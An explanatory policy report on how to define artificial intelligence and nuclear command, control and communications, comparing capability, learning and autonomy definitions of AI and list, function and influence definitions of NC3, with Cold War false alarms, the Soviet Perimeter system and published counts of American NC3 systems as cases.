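# Defining artificial intelligence and nuclear command, control and communications in policy

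## What the two terms refer to and what a definition has to do

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) refers to the people, procedures, command posts, sensors and communication links through which a government directs its nuclear weapons. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a looser term, referring to computer systems that do work people have usually thought only a human mind could do. Gen. Anthony Cotton, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, told the Senate in 2025 that AI would be central to modernising NC3 by processing data, sharing it with allies and supporting decisions. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, think it reasonable to assume that this work has already begun. Most of the large nuclear powers have promised that humans will keep control of nuclear decisions, but officials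 and experts still disagree about which software counts as AI and which equipment counts as NC3.

*Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) reports on a workshop that the Federation held in Washington on 27 February 2025 with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Thirty people from government, universities, think tanks and foundations attended, and one panel covered how to define AI and NC3. Jon Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson, who wrote a paper for participants to read beforehand, said this was needed because nuclear operations are specialised and largely secret, while AI is technical, fast-changing and new to many of the people who make policy.

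### What NC3 is for

American officials sum up the purpose of NC3 as "always/never". Cortino and Murphy (2026) explain the phrase in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. Crews must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, in any conditions, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without the president's authority. These requirements conflict because each extra check on an order makes a forgery less likely to get through but a genuine order more likely to arrive late. The United States has been building systems to meet both since the 1950s, one programme at a time, and specialists often call the result a patchwork.

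The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a forecast that sustaining and modernising them will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. The U.S. Department of Defense, in *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, sorts the elements into personnel, procedures, facilities, equipment and communications. The facilities include a command centre in the Pentagon and converted airliners that serve as flying command posts. The communications range from ordinary telephones to satellites that can work through the effects of a nuclear explosion. Discussions of software can easily overlook the people and written procedures that are also part of NC3.

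A missile warning shows how the parts work together. Infrared satellites detect a rocket's heat within minutes of lift-off, and ground radars then track the missile. Software compares the readings with thresholds that engineers set in advance, such as a strong enough heat signature or a ballistic track, and raises an alert when the readings cross them. According to Saltini and colleagues, the American system requires at least two independent sensor systems to detect a threat before it raises an alert. The U.S. Department of Defense wants the two to use different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, so that the same thing is unlikely to cause false readings in both.

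Another set of systems, Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, combines the sensor data with intelligence. Officers hold voice conferences with the sensor sites to check that the warning is valid. The commander of NORAD, the joint U.S. and Canadian warning command, then judges whether an attack on North America is in progress, and the assessment goes by emergency conference to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. If the president orders a strike, the order goes to bombers, missile silos and submarines. A Navy aircraft can relay it to submarines at sea if necessary. Machines have done much of the work in this sequence since long before anyone proposed adding a language model.

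### The five functions

American doctrine divides nuclear command, control and communications into five functions. *Air Force Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)* (2019), a U.S. Air Force instruction to its own units, takes its wording of them from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The armed forces' joint doctrine on nuclear operations, *JP 3-72*, also has five functions, but not quite the same ones. The table paraphrases the Air Force's wording and pairs each function with its nearest counterpart in the joint doctrine, though the matches are approximate.

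| Function | What it covers | Nearest counterpart in the joint doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces, before, during and after a crisis | Enabling the management and direction of forces |
| Planning | Writing and changing plans for the use of nuclear weapons and for operations that support it | Adaptive nuclear planning |
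| Situation monitoring | Gathering, assessing and passing on information about friendly and adversary forces, possible targets, new nuclear powers, and political, environmental and other events | Detection, warning and attack characterization |
| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons | Decision-making conferencing |
| Force direction | Preparing, sending and authenticating orders to use, stop using, destroy or disable weapons | Receiving and distributing presidential orders |

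The joint doctrine and Air Force definitions differ most on situation monitoring. The joint doctrine's definition covers detecting an attack and identifying its type. The Air Force's includes political events, and Cortino and Murphy count open sources among the inputs. Under the broader definition, an analyst reading foreign newspapers about a border dispute could be doing situation monitoring, even though that work would not count as a nuclear function under the narrower one. A drafter who writes "the five functions" into a rule therefore needs to specify which version they mean.

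Planning has shifted too. Saltini and colleagues note that the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, lists "adaptive nuclear planning" among the functions of nuclear command, control and communications. They read "adaptive" as a move away from fixed strike plans, towards AI tools that keep generating and re-ranking options as intelligence arrives. They may be right about what planners want, but the phrase is weak evidence for it, because *JP 3-72* already used it in 2019, when it meant only being ready to plan strikes on targets that commanders had just identified.

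The list also makes the functions look more separate than they are. Cortino and Murphy warn that the functions will blur together in a crisis, as leaders and operators try to reconcile conflicting inputs with little time.

### Authority and means

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear weapon operations through an established chain of command. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the means of exercising that authority. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force lieutenant general, calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means, with continuous, survivable and secure control of nuclear forces as the end that both serve. For example, a president's decision to hold fire is an act of NC2, while the line on which the president hears the warning and the officers who staff it are part of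 NC3.

Shanahan complains that people run NC2 and NC3 together under the label "nuclear enterprise", and official documents define them inconsistently. The U.S. Air Force assigns the five functions to NC2 and treats NC3 as the means of carrying them out, while the U.S. Department of Defense lists the same five as functions that NC3 itself performs. The difference affects what a rule would cover. A rule that AI must stay out of NC2 might be meant only to prevent a machine from exercising the president's authority, but under the Air Force's definition it could cover every row of the table, down to the maintenance of bombers. The outer boundary of NC3 is also disputed, and the public cannot fully follow that dispute because the Pentagon keeps its complete definition of the NC3 system secret.

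This vocabulary is also American. Other nuclear states have to solve the same problem but organise their systems differently. Saltini and colleagues describe the Russian network as vast and decades old, like the American one, and the Chinese network as much simpler and free of Cold War hardware. In India and Pakistan, bodies under the prime minister oversee the weapons, with command hubs close to the political centre. If an international text used the five functions, other governments would be asked to describe their forces in American categories.

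### Four kinds of software

The other term covers several quite different things.

Rule-based automation follows steps that people wrote in advance, typically as if/then statements such as "if the heat signature exceeds this value and the track looks ballistic, raise an alert". An engineer can read the rules and work out what the program will do with a given input. Most of its mistakes come from errors in the rules or from cases that nobody thought of. Some people call such programs "classic AI", and others do not call them AI.

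A trained predictive model gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a person. Developers show it many examples, such as satellite images with and without mobile missile launchers, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers fit the examples. These models classify, forecast and detect anomalies. The Federation of American Scientists warns that they can behave in ways their designers did not anticipate, and that AI systems often struggle when real conditions differ from those in training. The second weakness is a problem for nuclear warning because there has never been a nuclear missile attack to learn from.

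Generative AI also learns from data, but it produces new text, images, audio or video. The best-known examples are language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write in response to a user's request. A language model can summarise a long file or draft a paper setting out options, but it can also produce false statements in the same confident prose as true ones.

An AI agent is a model combined with memory, tools and a control loop that carries it from one step to the next (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*). It works from a goal instead of a set procedure, acts on its surroundings without a person in between, and adapts when something unforeseen happens. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a programme in which agents will continuously scan defence intelligence and operational systems and present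 commanders with options.

The four kinds mix in practice. An agent usually has a generative model inside it, and a warning system could pass a trained model's output to handwritten rules. Richard and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, so there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether something is an agent.

### The work a definition does in policy

Policy definitions have to do more than dictionary definitions, which only have to help a reader understand a term. Three uses matter most for AI in NC3.

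A definition determines what a rule covers, which lawyers call the rule's material scope. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, sets out six requirements for such a definition. It must not be over-inclusive, covering cases that the rule's purpose gives no reason to regulate, or under-inclusive, missing cases that the rule should cover. A ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions would be over-inclusive if its wording also outlawed the spam filter on a base's e-mail, and under-inclusive if a program that picks targets fell outside it because its maker sells it as "analytics". The definition must also be precise, so that anyone can tell clearly whether a case falls inside it; understandable to people without expert knowledge; practicable, so that an official can apply it with little effort and ordinary information; and flexible, so that technical progress does not make its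 wording obsolete.

These requirements conflict. A definition that names today's techniques is precise but will soon be out of date, while one that refers to machines doing intelligent things will last for decades but have no clear boundary. Schuett also derives the six requirements from European and American law, under which a vague or disproportionate rule can be invalid. Summit statements and internal military directives rarely face that test, so for nuclear policy the requirements are good advice, not legal conditions.

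A rule's scope also depends on whether it applies to an AI model or to the larger system that contains it. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear, consistent line between the two. They cite Italy's data protection authority, which banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data behind it. The service came back after OpenAI added disclosures, but the data may have stayed embedded in the underlying model, where the remedy didn't address it. A military could face the same problem if it approved one model and then built several systems on it, some for conventional forces and some for nuclear ones.

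A definition also determines what an assessor counts as AI. Participants at the 2025 workshop broadly agreed that AI was already present in parts of NC2 and NC3, mainly in early warning and signal processing. Seven months later Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. Both are informed judgements, and they probably differ at least partly because they use "AI" differently. The workshop report counts "classic AI", and its example of American use is the merging of early-warning data from several command centres. Shanahan worries about computer vision, language models and agents. The American network has relied on AI for years in the report's sense of the term, but may have none in Shanahan's. The Federation of American Scientists' own usage also varies, since the paper that participants read in advance says that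 in the context of NC3 the term generally means systems that learn from data.

Finally, a definition has to let one state check whether another is keeping its commitments. Wolfsthal and Stephenson list verification as a topic for discussion and note that arms control has historically dealt with warheads and delivery vehicles, not with the digital infrastructure behind them. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but nothing observable from outside a command post shows whether its software learned its behaviour from data or follows handwritten rules. An inspector inside would need access to the program itself.

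Sun and colleagues distinguish conceptual definitions, which explain what a thing is, from operational ones, which someone can apply to a case. For the neural networks now in common use, they define a model operationally as its trained parameters plus its architecture, and an inspector with access could at least look for those. Getting access is the hard part when governments will not publish a full list of their NC3 systems. The Federation of American Scientists therefore recommends that nuclear powers begin their talks with confidence-building measures and shared terminology, and leave more ambitious agreements for later.

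### Five test systems

People easily agree on abstract definitions and tend to disagree only when someone applies them to a particular machine. The following five systems differ in technique, function and the network they run on, so a definition of AI or NC3 has to make clear whether it covers each one.

1. The fusion program is rule-based software that merges data from warning sensors, such as satellites and radars, into a single picture.
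2. The launch detector is a trained model that spots missile launches in satellite data.
3. The intelligence summariser is a language model that condenses intelligence reports on a conventional military network.
4. The parts forecaster is a trained model that predicts which components of missiles or bombers are about to fail.
5. The retaliation system is an automated arrangement, such as the Soviet Union's Perimeter, for getting a launch order to the missile forces after an attack has killed or cut off the leadership.

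## What counts as artificial intelligence

Officials and researchers define artificial intelligence in three main ways: by the work a system does, by whether it learned its behaviour from data, or by how much it does without a person. Almost everyone calls a chatbot AI whichever definition they use, but the choice strongly affects whether the older software that has handled missile warnings since the Cold War counts.

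### Capability definitions

The broadest definitions of AI include any computer system that does work that has usually required human intelligence. The U.S. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported to Congress and the president in 2021, defined AI as a computer's ability to solve problems and perform "tasks that have traditionally required human intelligence to solve". The Federation of American Scientists quoted this definition in its workshop paper but objected that it leaves out much of the complexity. The Australian Army's definition is similar but also includes functions beyond human capacity, as Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues report in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026).

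One of the two definitions of AI in American law is in section 238 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019. It lists five descriptions of AI, and a system needs to fit only one. One description covers systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, planning or communication. Another covers systems that work in unpredictable conditions without significant human oversight, or that learn from experience, so the list also includes elements of the definitions based on learning and autonomy.

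The other definition, in 15 U.S.C. 9401, is narrower. It covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by humans and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The Pentagon's manual 5000.101 (2024) uses the same wording, and a White House order of January 2025 adopted the statutory definition.

Outside the United States, the usual reference is the definition of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. It defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as forecasts, new material, advice or choices. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends on what counts as inferring. A background paper on nuclear weapons and AI from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) uses a simplified version of the OECD definition and counts rule-based missile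 warning as AI. The European Union's AI Act uses almost the same words as the OECD, but its preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. The fusion program, which merges warning data by handwritten rules, could therefore count as AI under SIPRI's approach but not under the AI Act.

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act places no duties on a nuclear command. Policy drafters can still borrow its vocabulary.

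The argument for capability definitions is that they are broad. They cover a product even if the contractor calls it "analytics", and new techniques do not make them obsolete. A rule written in 1985 with the commission's definition would have covered today's language models.

The definition's breadth also makes it hard to apply. A pocket calculator could qualify, because it does sums that clerks once did by hand and "traditionally" doesn't specify a date. Taken literally, the commission's wording would cover most of the software in a command post, and a ban based on it would be unworkable.

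Narrower wording leaves gaps, however. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a system merging data from many sensors into a common picture for commanders is still AI. But a manufacturer could argue that it falls outside the definition in 15 U.S.C. 9401 because it makes no prediction, recommendation or decision.

### Learning definitions

Wolfsthal and Stephenson, in the same workshop paper, wrote that in the context of nuclear command, control and communications AI generally refers to "machine-learning-based systems that learn from large volumes of data". They contrasted these systems with traditional software built from if/then statements. The usage is also common outside nuclear policy. SIPRI's *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020) notes that companies and governments that talk about investing in AI mostly mean machine learning.

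A model stores what it learns in training as numbers called parameters, and some models keep adjusting theirs after deployment. Developers can also change what a large general model does at fairly low cost by retraining it on a small, specialised set of data, which is called fine-tuning.

These systems differ in that nobody wrote down how they behave. If the fusion program raises a false alert, an engineer can find the rule responsible. Engineers can see a trained network's inputs and outputs but struggle to explain the steps between.

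SIPRI's 2020 study describes two experiments in which trained image-recognition software made errors that a person would not. In one, researchers altered images too slightly for a person to notice, and the software mislabelled them completely. In the other, researchers produced images that were meaningless to people, and the software identified them as familiar objects with over 99 per cent confidence. An enemy could exploit such weaknesses or, as Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green warn in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), tamper with the training data so that a model learns the wrong thing. Reading the source code would not reveal either problem, which is a good argument for giving trained systems their own category and tests.

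The definition also draws a firmer line than "human intelligence" does, though not a perfectly sharp one. An engineer who studies 500 recorded launches and picks a heat threshold for the alarm has written a rule by hand, while a program that picks the same threshold from the same launches has learned it. The two alarms will behave identically.

The more serious drawback of a definition based on learning is that it excludes nearly all the machinery the superpowers relied on during the Cold War, including the machinery that went wrong.

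### Autonomy definitions

A third approach classifies a system by what it can do without human intervention, not by its intelligence or technique. The 2023 version of the U.S. Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon could meet this definition whether it runs on a neural network or handwritten code.

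SIPRI's 2020 study defines autonomy, in weapons and other machines, as the ability to carry out a task without human input, through programming that interacts with the machine's surroundings. The programming can consist of explicit or learned rules.

This approach stays closest to the human control that governments have promised. The same rule would cover a relay from the 1980s and an AI agent from this year if neither waited for a person before acting, and advances in programming would not change that.

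Autonomy is a matter of degree, and people measure it differently. SIPRI distinguishes three measures: the role left to humans, the sophistication of the machine's decisions, and the number and type of functions it performs. An intercontinental missile steers itself to its target after launch, so it is highly autonomous by the first measure, but few people would call a 1960s missile AI.

The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, sets an even stricter test. It calls a system "automated" if it follows rules that permit no deviation, and "autonomous" only if it can compose courses of action and choose among them. Under these definitions, a machine that launched missiles on a fixed trigger would be automated, not autonomous, however little say people had in the launch. Experts have argued for years over how to define autonomous weapons without reaching agreement.

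An autonomy definition modelled on the directive would also leave out systems that only inform people. The Soviet Union had one in the 1980s, a KGB computer program called VRYAN. It could not launch anything, but it tracked the balance of forces between the superpowers and was meant to show Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first. Horowitz and colleagues report that intelligence officers tended to send in material that fitted their leaders' belief that the United States wanted a first-strike advantage. The program's assessments then strengthened that belief.

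### Automation in nuclear warning

Nuclear warning began to rely on machines in the 1950s, when the United States built a line of distant radars and a computer-controlled air defence network, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, to defend against Soviet bombers. Automation became more important with the arrival of missiles, as John Borrie explains in SIPRI's *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019). Ballistic missiles spend most of their flight outside the atmosphere and are hard to shoot down, and submarines could fire them from unexpected directions at short range. Both superpowers prepared to launch their own missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads landed, so every minute a computer saved in processing radar data gave leaders another minute to decide.

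Machines also transmitted orders. The U.S. Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which dates from the 1960s, sends emergency messages to the nuclear forces. A person had to start it, but Horowitz and colleagues note that it could then deliver the message even if an attack destroyed the command centres. It was still using 8-inch floppy disks in 2016, and the Air Force reportedly replaced them with solid-state storage in 2019.

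All of these programs ran on rules that people had written. SIPRI's 2024 paper attributes their long use in warning to their predictability and transparency, but three famous false alarms show the limits of both.

On 9 November 1979, computers at three American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the raw satellite and radar data, found no missiles and cancelled the alert, though missile crews had already received a preliminary warning. A simulated attack meant for an exercise had got into the live warning system.

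On 3 June 1980, U.S. commanders called Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, to report 220 incoming missiles, then called again to raise the figure to 2,200. In a third call, he learned it was a false alarm, which technicians traced to a faulty computer chip that cost less than a dollar.

The third alarm came on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles. Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and reported a malfunction. The satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile plumes. Petrov later said he had put the odds that the attack was real at about even. Horowitz and colleagues note that his screen displayed "launch" and "missile strike", although the sensor had measured only a flash. The system's designers had built the interpretation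 of the flash as a missile launch into the display.

None of the three systems had learned anything from data. A rule confined to machine learning would have applied to none of them.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union also built the best-known example of automation for launching nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s, its leaders feared that an American first strike could kill them before they could order a response, and that the missile defences President Reagan was proposing would then stop any remaining Soviet missiles. They responded by building Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand, which by most accounts entered service in 1985.

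SIPRI's 2020 study reduces the logic of the Soviet Perimeter system to one if–then rule with three conditions: someone had switched the system on, a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil, and the communications link to the General Staff's war room was dead. If the link still worked, the system did nothing, on the assumption that the leaders were alive and could decide for themselves. If all three conditions held, it passed launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker, who could then fire rockets that would fly over the country broadcasting launch codes to the missile silos.

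Horowitz and colleagues add details from interviews with former Soviet officers. Sensors for light, radiation, seismic shocks and air pressure detected the explosions. The system then waited for a set period, somewhere between about 15 minutes and an hour, in case an order to halt arrived.

Perimeter seems to have been meant to calm Soviet leaders in a crisis. A leader who knew that retaliation was certain could switch the system on and wait, instead of launching on an ambiguous warning for fear of losing the weapons. This would also explain why Moscow kept it secret, since the reassurance was for its own leaders. The United States had similar signal rockets but never linked them to an automatic trigger, because it feared an accident.

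Some of the former officers said that the Soviet Union studied such a system but never deployed it, and it is unclear whether they meant the crewed version or a fully automatic one. Others confirmed that it was active but were vague about how much of it was automatic. Borrie thinks that Perimeter was the set of signal rockets and Dead Hand was the wider arrangement that could have used them. The American think tank RAND describes Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. This description could fit either a machine acting alone or a system with officers in a bunker, since those officers were not national leaders.

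How much of Perimeter remains today is unclear. Nicholas Thompson, a journalist who interviewed a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces, said in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) that it was still in place but "on lower alert". The blog post *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates a later Russian news agency headline as saying that the system "has been modernized". SIPRI's 2020 study mentions similar reports and concludes that outsiders cannot tell whether the upgrades involve AI.

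### How the boundaries move

Perimeter also shows how inconsistently people apply the label. Borrie writes that the system was not "intelligent" at all and was more like an automated telephone exchange. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the White House, mentions it in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* as an early point where AI and nuclear weapons met. Engadget's headline, *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, goes further and calls the system an AI. All three sources describe roughly the same three conditions.

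More often, people stop calling a technique AI once it becomes routine. Rule-based "expert systems", which apply a specialist's knowledge as a set of if–then rules, were the main commercial hope for AI in the 1980s. Horowitz and colleagues accept that such programs are "first wave" AI and that nuclear forces have used them for decades, but call them "automated" or "autonomous" systems. Trained models may well lose the label too, as image recognition on phones already has.

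The commission's definition works fairly well here because merging radar reports was once skilled human work, and that history does not change. A definition based on learning also works, as long as the drafter writes "behaviour learned from data" into the text instead of relying on the word "AI" to convey that meaning.

Systems that combine machine learning with handwritten rules are harder to classify. The warning command NORAD uses a tool called Pathfinder to fuse data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) lists it under machine learning, but fusion is also the standard example of rule-based AI in the nuclear field. A single product could easily use a trained model to classify each signal and handwritten rules to combine the results. A definition based on learning must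 therefore also say whether one trained component makes the whole system AI. It is safer to count the whole system, because an error in that component passes through the rules to the officer reading the screen.

Mishra and Reiner recommend expert systems for nuclear use because these are deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. But they also write that expert systems use machine learning and improve with experience, which would make the output change over time. Determinism is a poor way to distinguish expert systems from neural networks in any case, since a trained network with fixed parameters can also give the same output every time, though it has no set of rules that a person can read.

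The line between predictive and generative AI is already difficult to draw for general models, which developers can fine-tune for very different tasks. A language model that summarizes intelligence reports could also be asked how likely an attack is, and its answer would be a forecast in generated prose. Wolfsthal and Stephenson expect the line to blur as AI agents combine both kinds. Some drafters may still want to separate the two, because participants at the Federation's workshop saw more risk when the discussion turned to generative systems. A rule against "generative AI" would need to specify whether it restricts the model or the task.

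The last difficulty is that AI could enter nuclear command, control and communications without anyone deciding to adopt it. Wolfsthal and Stephenson warn that, as ordinary computing comes to depend on AI for basic functions, the technology "may blend by default" with the core systems. Antivirus software is a plausible route. Older products look for the signatures of known malicious programs, while newer methods use machine learning to detect unusual activity. A supplier could switch from one to the other in a routine update without changing the product's name or purpose.

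Nothing would have changed under a capability definition, because the software does the same work as before, but under a learning definition the workstation would have acquired an AI system overnight, possibly without its owner knowing. The reclassification is awkward for record-keepers but useful, because the software can now fail in different ways. A learning definition therefore works only if suppliers have to report changes in technique as well as function. Obsolete hardware has probably kept such updates out of parts of the American network until now, and modernisation will remove that protection.

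### Sorting the five test systems

The table applies each approach to the five test systems. The capability column uses the commission's wording, and the autonomy column extends the test in Directive 3000.09 from weapons to any system that acts without a person.

| Test system | Capability | Learning | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion program | AI: people once combined these reports themselves | Not AI: engineers wrote its rules | Outside: it reports to officers |
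| Launch detector | AI: it interprets images | AI: it learned from satellite data | Outside, if officers check its alerts |
| Intelligence summariser | AI: it reads and writes | AI: it is a trained language model | Outside: it only informs |
| Parts forecaster | AI: it does a maintenance expert's work | AI: it learned from data | Outside, unless it orders repairs itself |
| Retaliation system | AI: it judges whether leaders can still command | Not AI as first built; unknown since the reported upgrades | Outside with a crew in the bunker; inside without one |

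The three trained systems are AI under both the capability and learning definitions. The fusion program and the retaliation system, the two closest to warning and launch, are AI only under the capability definition. A government that adopted a learning definition could therefore truthfully report no AI in warning or launch while depending on automation for both.

The classifications in the first column would be less clear under other capability-based definitions. Under the OECD's definition, the retaliation system counts as AI only if its three-part rule "infers" something. SIPRI describes Perimeter as a system that would "infer" that the leaders are dead when the link fails, but the European Union interprets a nearly identical definition in a way that would probably exclude it.

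The autonomy column depends most on the wording of the definition. Under SIPRI's broader definition, carrying out a task without human input, the fusion program and the launch detector would both count as autonomous, since each processes its data unaided. Under the directive's exact wording, even a Perimeter without a crew might not count, because planners would have chosen the missiles' targets years earlier, so the system would not be selecting any.

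The crewed version is the hardest case. Borrie quotes a description of the duty officers as "just another cog in an automatic, regimented system", drilled to follow a checklist whose conditions the machine had already confirmed. If that is accurate, the person between the trigger and the launch order might not have stopped the order.

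## What counts as nuclear command, control and communications

There are three common ways to decide whether a system belongs to NC3. A government can keep an official list. A drafter can count whatever performs a nuclear command function, such as detecting an attack or sending an order. Or an analyst can count whatever influences the people who decide, including systems not built for nuclear purposes. Experts often mean different sets of systems when they use the term NC3.

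### The official list

According to Malone in *AFNWC's NC3 Integration Directorate celebrates 10-year anniversary*, a review of the American nuclear enterprise in 2015 described NC3 systems as "fractured and ill-defined". The U.S. Air Force set up an office that year to integrate its share of them. It has also grouped its NC3 communications systems and components into a single weapon system, AN/USQ-225, under the command that runs its missiles and bombers.

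The main advantage of a list is that someone is accountable for every item on it. In 2018 the defense secretary made the head of U.S. Strategic Command the single operational commander for NC3. Congress later gave NC3 its own budget category and required a yearly assessment of spending on it, as the Congressional Research Service reports. An official can check the list to see whether a rule covers a particular radar.

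Listing NC3 as a weapon may also create legal duties. *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019) summarises a workshop of fifty specialists at Stanford University, where one argument was that treating NC3 as a weapons system obliges a state to review it under the law of war. Some participants thought states already had this duty.

Nuclear certification is a stricter standard than listing. In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026), a former Pentagon space adviser (not the Hayes of the workshop report), describes it as a formal process to ensure that a system will perform exactly as intended, even under attack. The certified systems include the infrared satellites that detect missile launches, the sensors that detect nuclear explosions, and the protected Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) communications satellites.

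A list of certified NC3 systems goes out of date when practice changes before the list is updated. The Pentagon is fielding networks of many smaller satellites, some of them commercial, and Hays warns that it is doing so faster than anyone can work out how to certify them. A signal from the certified infrared satellites might be enough to wake the president, but it is still unclear how much weight officers should give to poorer data from an uncertified network. If they come to rely on that data, the network will be used for NC3 without being on the list.

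### A definition by function

A functional definition would cover such a network from the day officers began to use it, because it counts any system that carries out one of the five functions of NC3, whoever owns the system and however official documents classify it. It also applies to different countries better than a list does, because every nuclear state has to pass orders to its forces, however it organises this. Outsiders can apply it to any system that a government has described in public.

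What counts as NC3 depends on how a definition words the functions. A U.S. Air Force budget document for 2020 describes NC3 as the connection from the president or the secretary of defense to the nuclear forces. Taken alone, that description covers the line that carries orders out but not the radars that send warnings in. The Congressional Research Service also includes sensing, planning and conferences between leaders. The Air Force's own list of five functions is wider still because it includes maintaining the weapons. Participants at the workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists also treated maintenance as part of the NC3 network.

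Many systems perform a nuclear function only some of the time. Hays separates the large radars built for missile warning from "contributing" sensors, such as the radars on Navy cruisers and destroyers, which mainly serve missile defence but can add tracking data. Hays's third group, "collateral" sensors, includes some weather radars that occasionally pick up something useful by chance. A functional definition covering anything able to help would include the weather radars, while one limited to purpose-built equipment would exclude the ships' radars. The most sensible threshold is probably whether commanders plan to use the system for a nuclear function, which would include the ships' radars but not the weather radars.

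### A definition by influence

Shanahan makes the strongest case for a broader definition, arguing that even the fullest descriptions of NC3 leave out a "staggering number" of other networks, sensors and platforms that feed into it or could. One of his examples is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses image-recognition models to analyse surveillance data. If such a model labelled a convoy of trucks as missile launchers, an analyst might repeat the label in a report and a planner might use the report in a briefing. The president's advisers could then hear that an enemy was dispersing its nuclear forces, without anyone in the room knowing that the claim came from a model.

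The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, similarly argues that keeping a person in charge of the decision may be necessary but not enough if AI and other new technologies make that person's information unreliable. The history of the KGB's VRYAN program supports this concern. The program fed Soviet leaders' fear of an American first strike, but because it was an intelligence tool, it might well have been missing from any list of command systems.

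The influence definition is hard to apply because influence has no clear limit. Presidents watch television, and Hayes and colleagues mention counterfeit social media posts among the false information that could mislead leaders in a crisis. Taken literally, the definition would make a news channel part of NC3.

The definition therefore needs a limit. One option is to count a system only if its output reaches nuclear decision-makers through official channels. This would exclude the news channel but include the model that labelled the trucks. Applying this rule would still be laborious because someone would have to trace each output through several offices.

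Others keep the term as it is and name the surrounding systems separately. CNAS (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats NC3 as one category and the entanglement of AI-enabled conventional systems with nuclear risks as another. The Federation of American Scientists uses "NC3 adjacent" for programmes such as training, simulations and war games. The term "adjacent system" is useful for anything outside the official list whose output can reach nuclear decision-makers, but it leaves open whether a rule should cover such systems.

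### Counting American systems

Published counts of American NC3 systems range from about 100 to more than 250. Several come from the sources above, and another comes from *Nuclear Command, Control, & Communications*, a summary of a Pentagon budget line on the commercial website HigherGov.

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 107 | Gen. Robin Rand in 2017, quoted by Hayes and colleagues | "Different systems", from satellite links to command-post terminals |
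| 109 and 160 | Two papers at the 2019 workshop, according to Hayes and colleagues | NC3 systems |
| Over 100 | Shanahan | NC3 systems that the Air Force alone owns |
| About 200 | HigherGov | Systems, platforms, networks and applications |
| Over 200 | Federation of American Scientists | Programs of record |
| Over 250 | Federation of American Scientists | Separate programs |
| 204, later 250 | Congressional Research Service | Individual ground, space and airborne systems across the Defense Department |
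| Over 250 | Cortino and Murphy | Individual components |

Much of the disagreement over what counts as nuclear command, control and communications comes from the unit being counted. A program of record is an approved purchasing programme with its own funding, and one programme can buy several systems. A satellite network could count as one system, as many satellites, or as satellites plus ground terminals. An "application" may be only a piece of software.

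The figure of 107 also seems to have changed meaning. Hayes and colleagues use it for the whole American network, but Rand was probably counting only the Air Force's share, since he headed its Global Strike Command at the time and the number is close to Shanahan's figure for that service alone. If so, the workshop's comparison of 107 with 160 was between part of the network and something closer to the whole.

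In October 2024 the Congressional Research Service reported that "some estimate" 204 systems, and by August 2025 it had raised the figure to 250. The Pentagon is unlikely to have fielded 46 new nuclear command systems in ten months. The increase more likely reflects a new way of counting, though the estimates are unattributed and outsiders cannot confirm this. Cortino and Murphy cite the same service, so their "over 250" does not independently confirm the figure.

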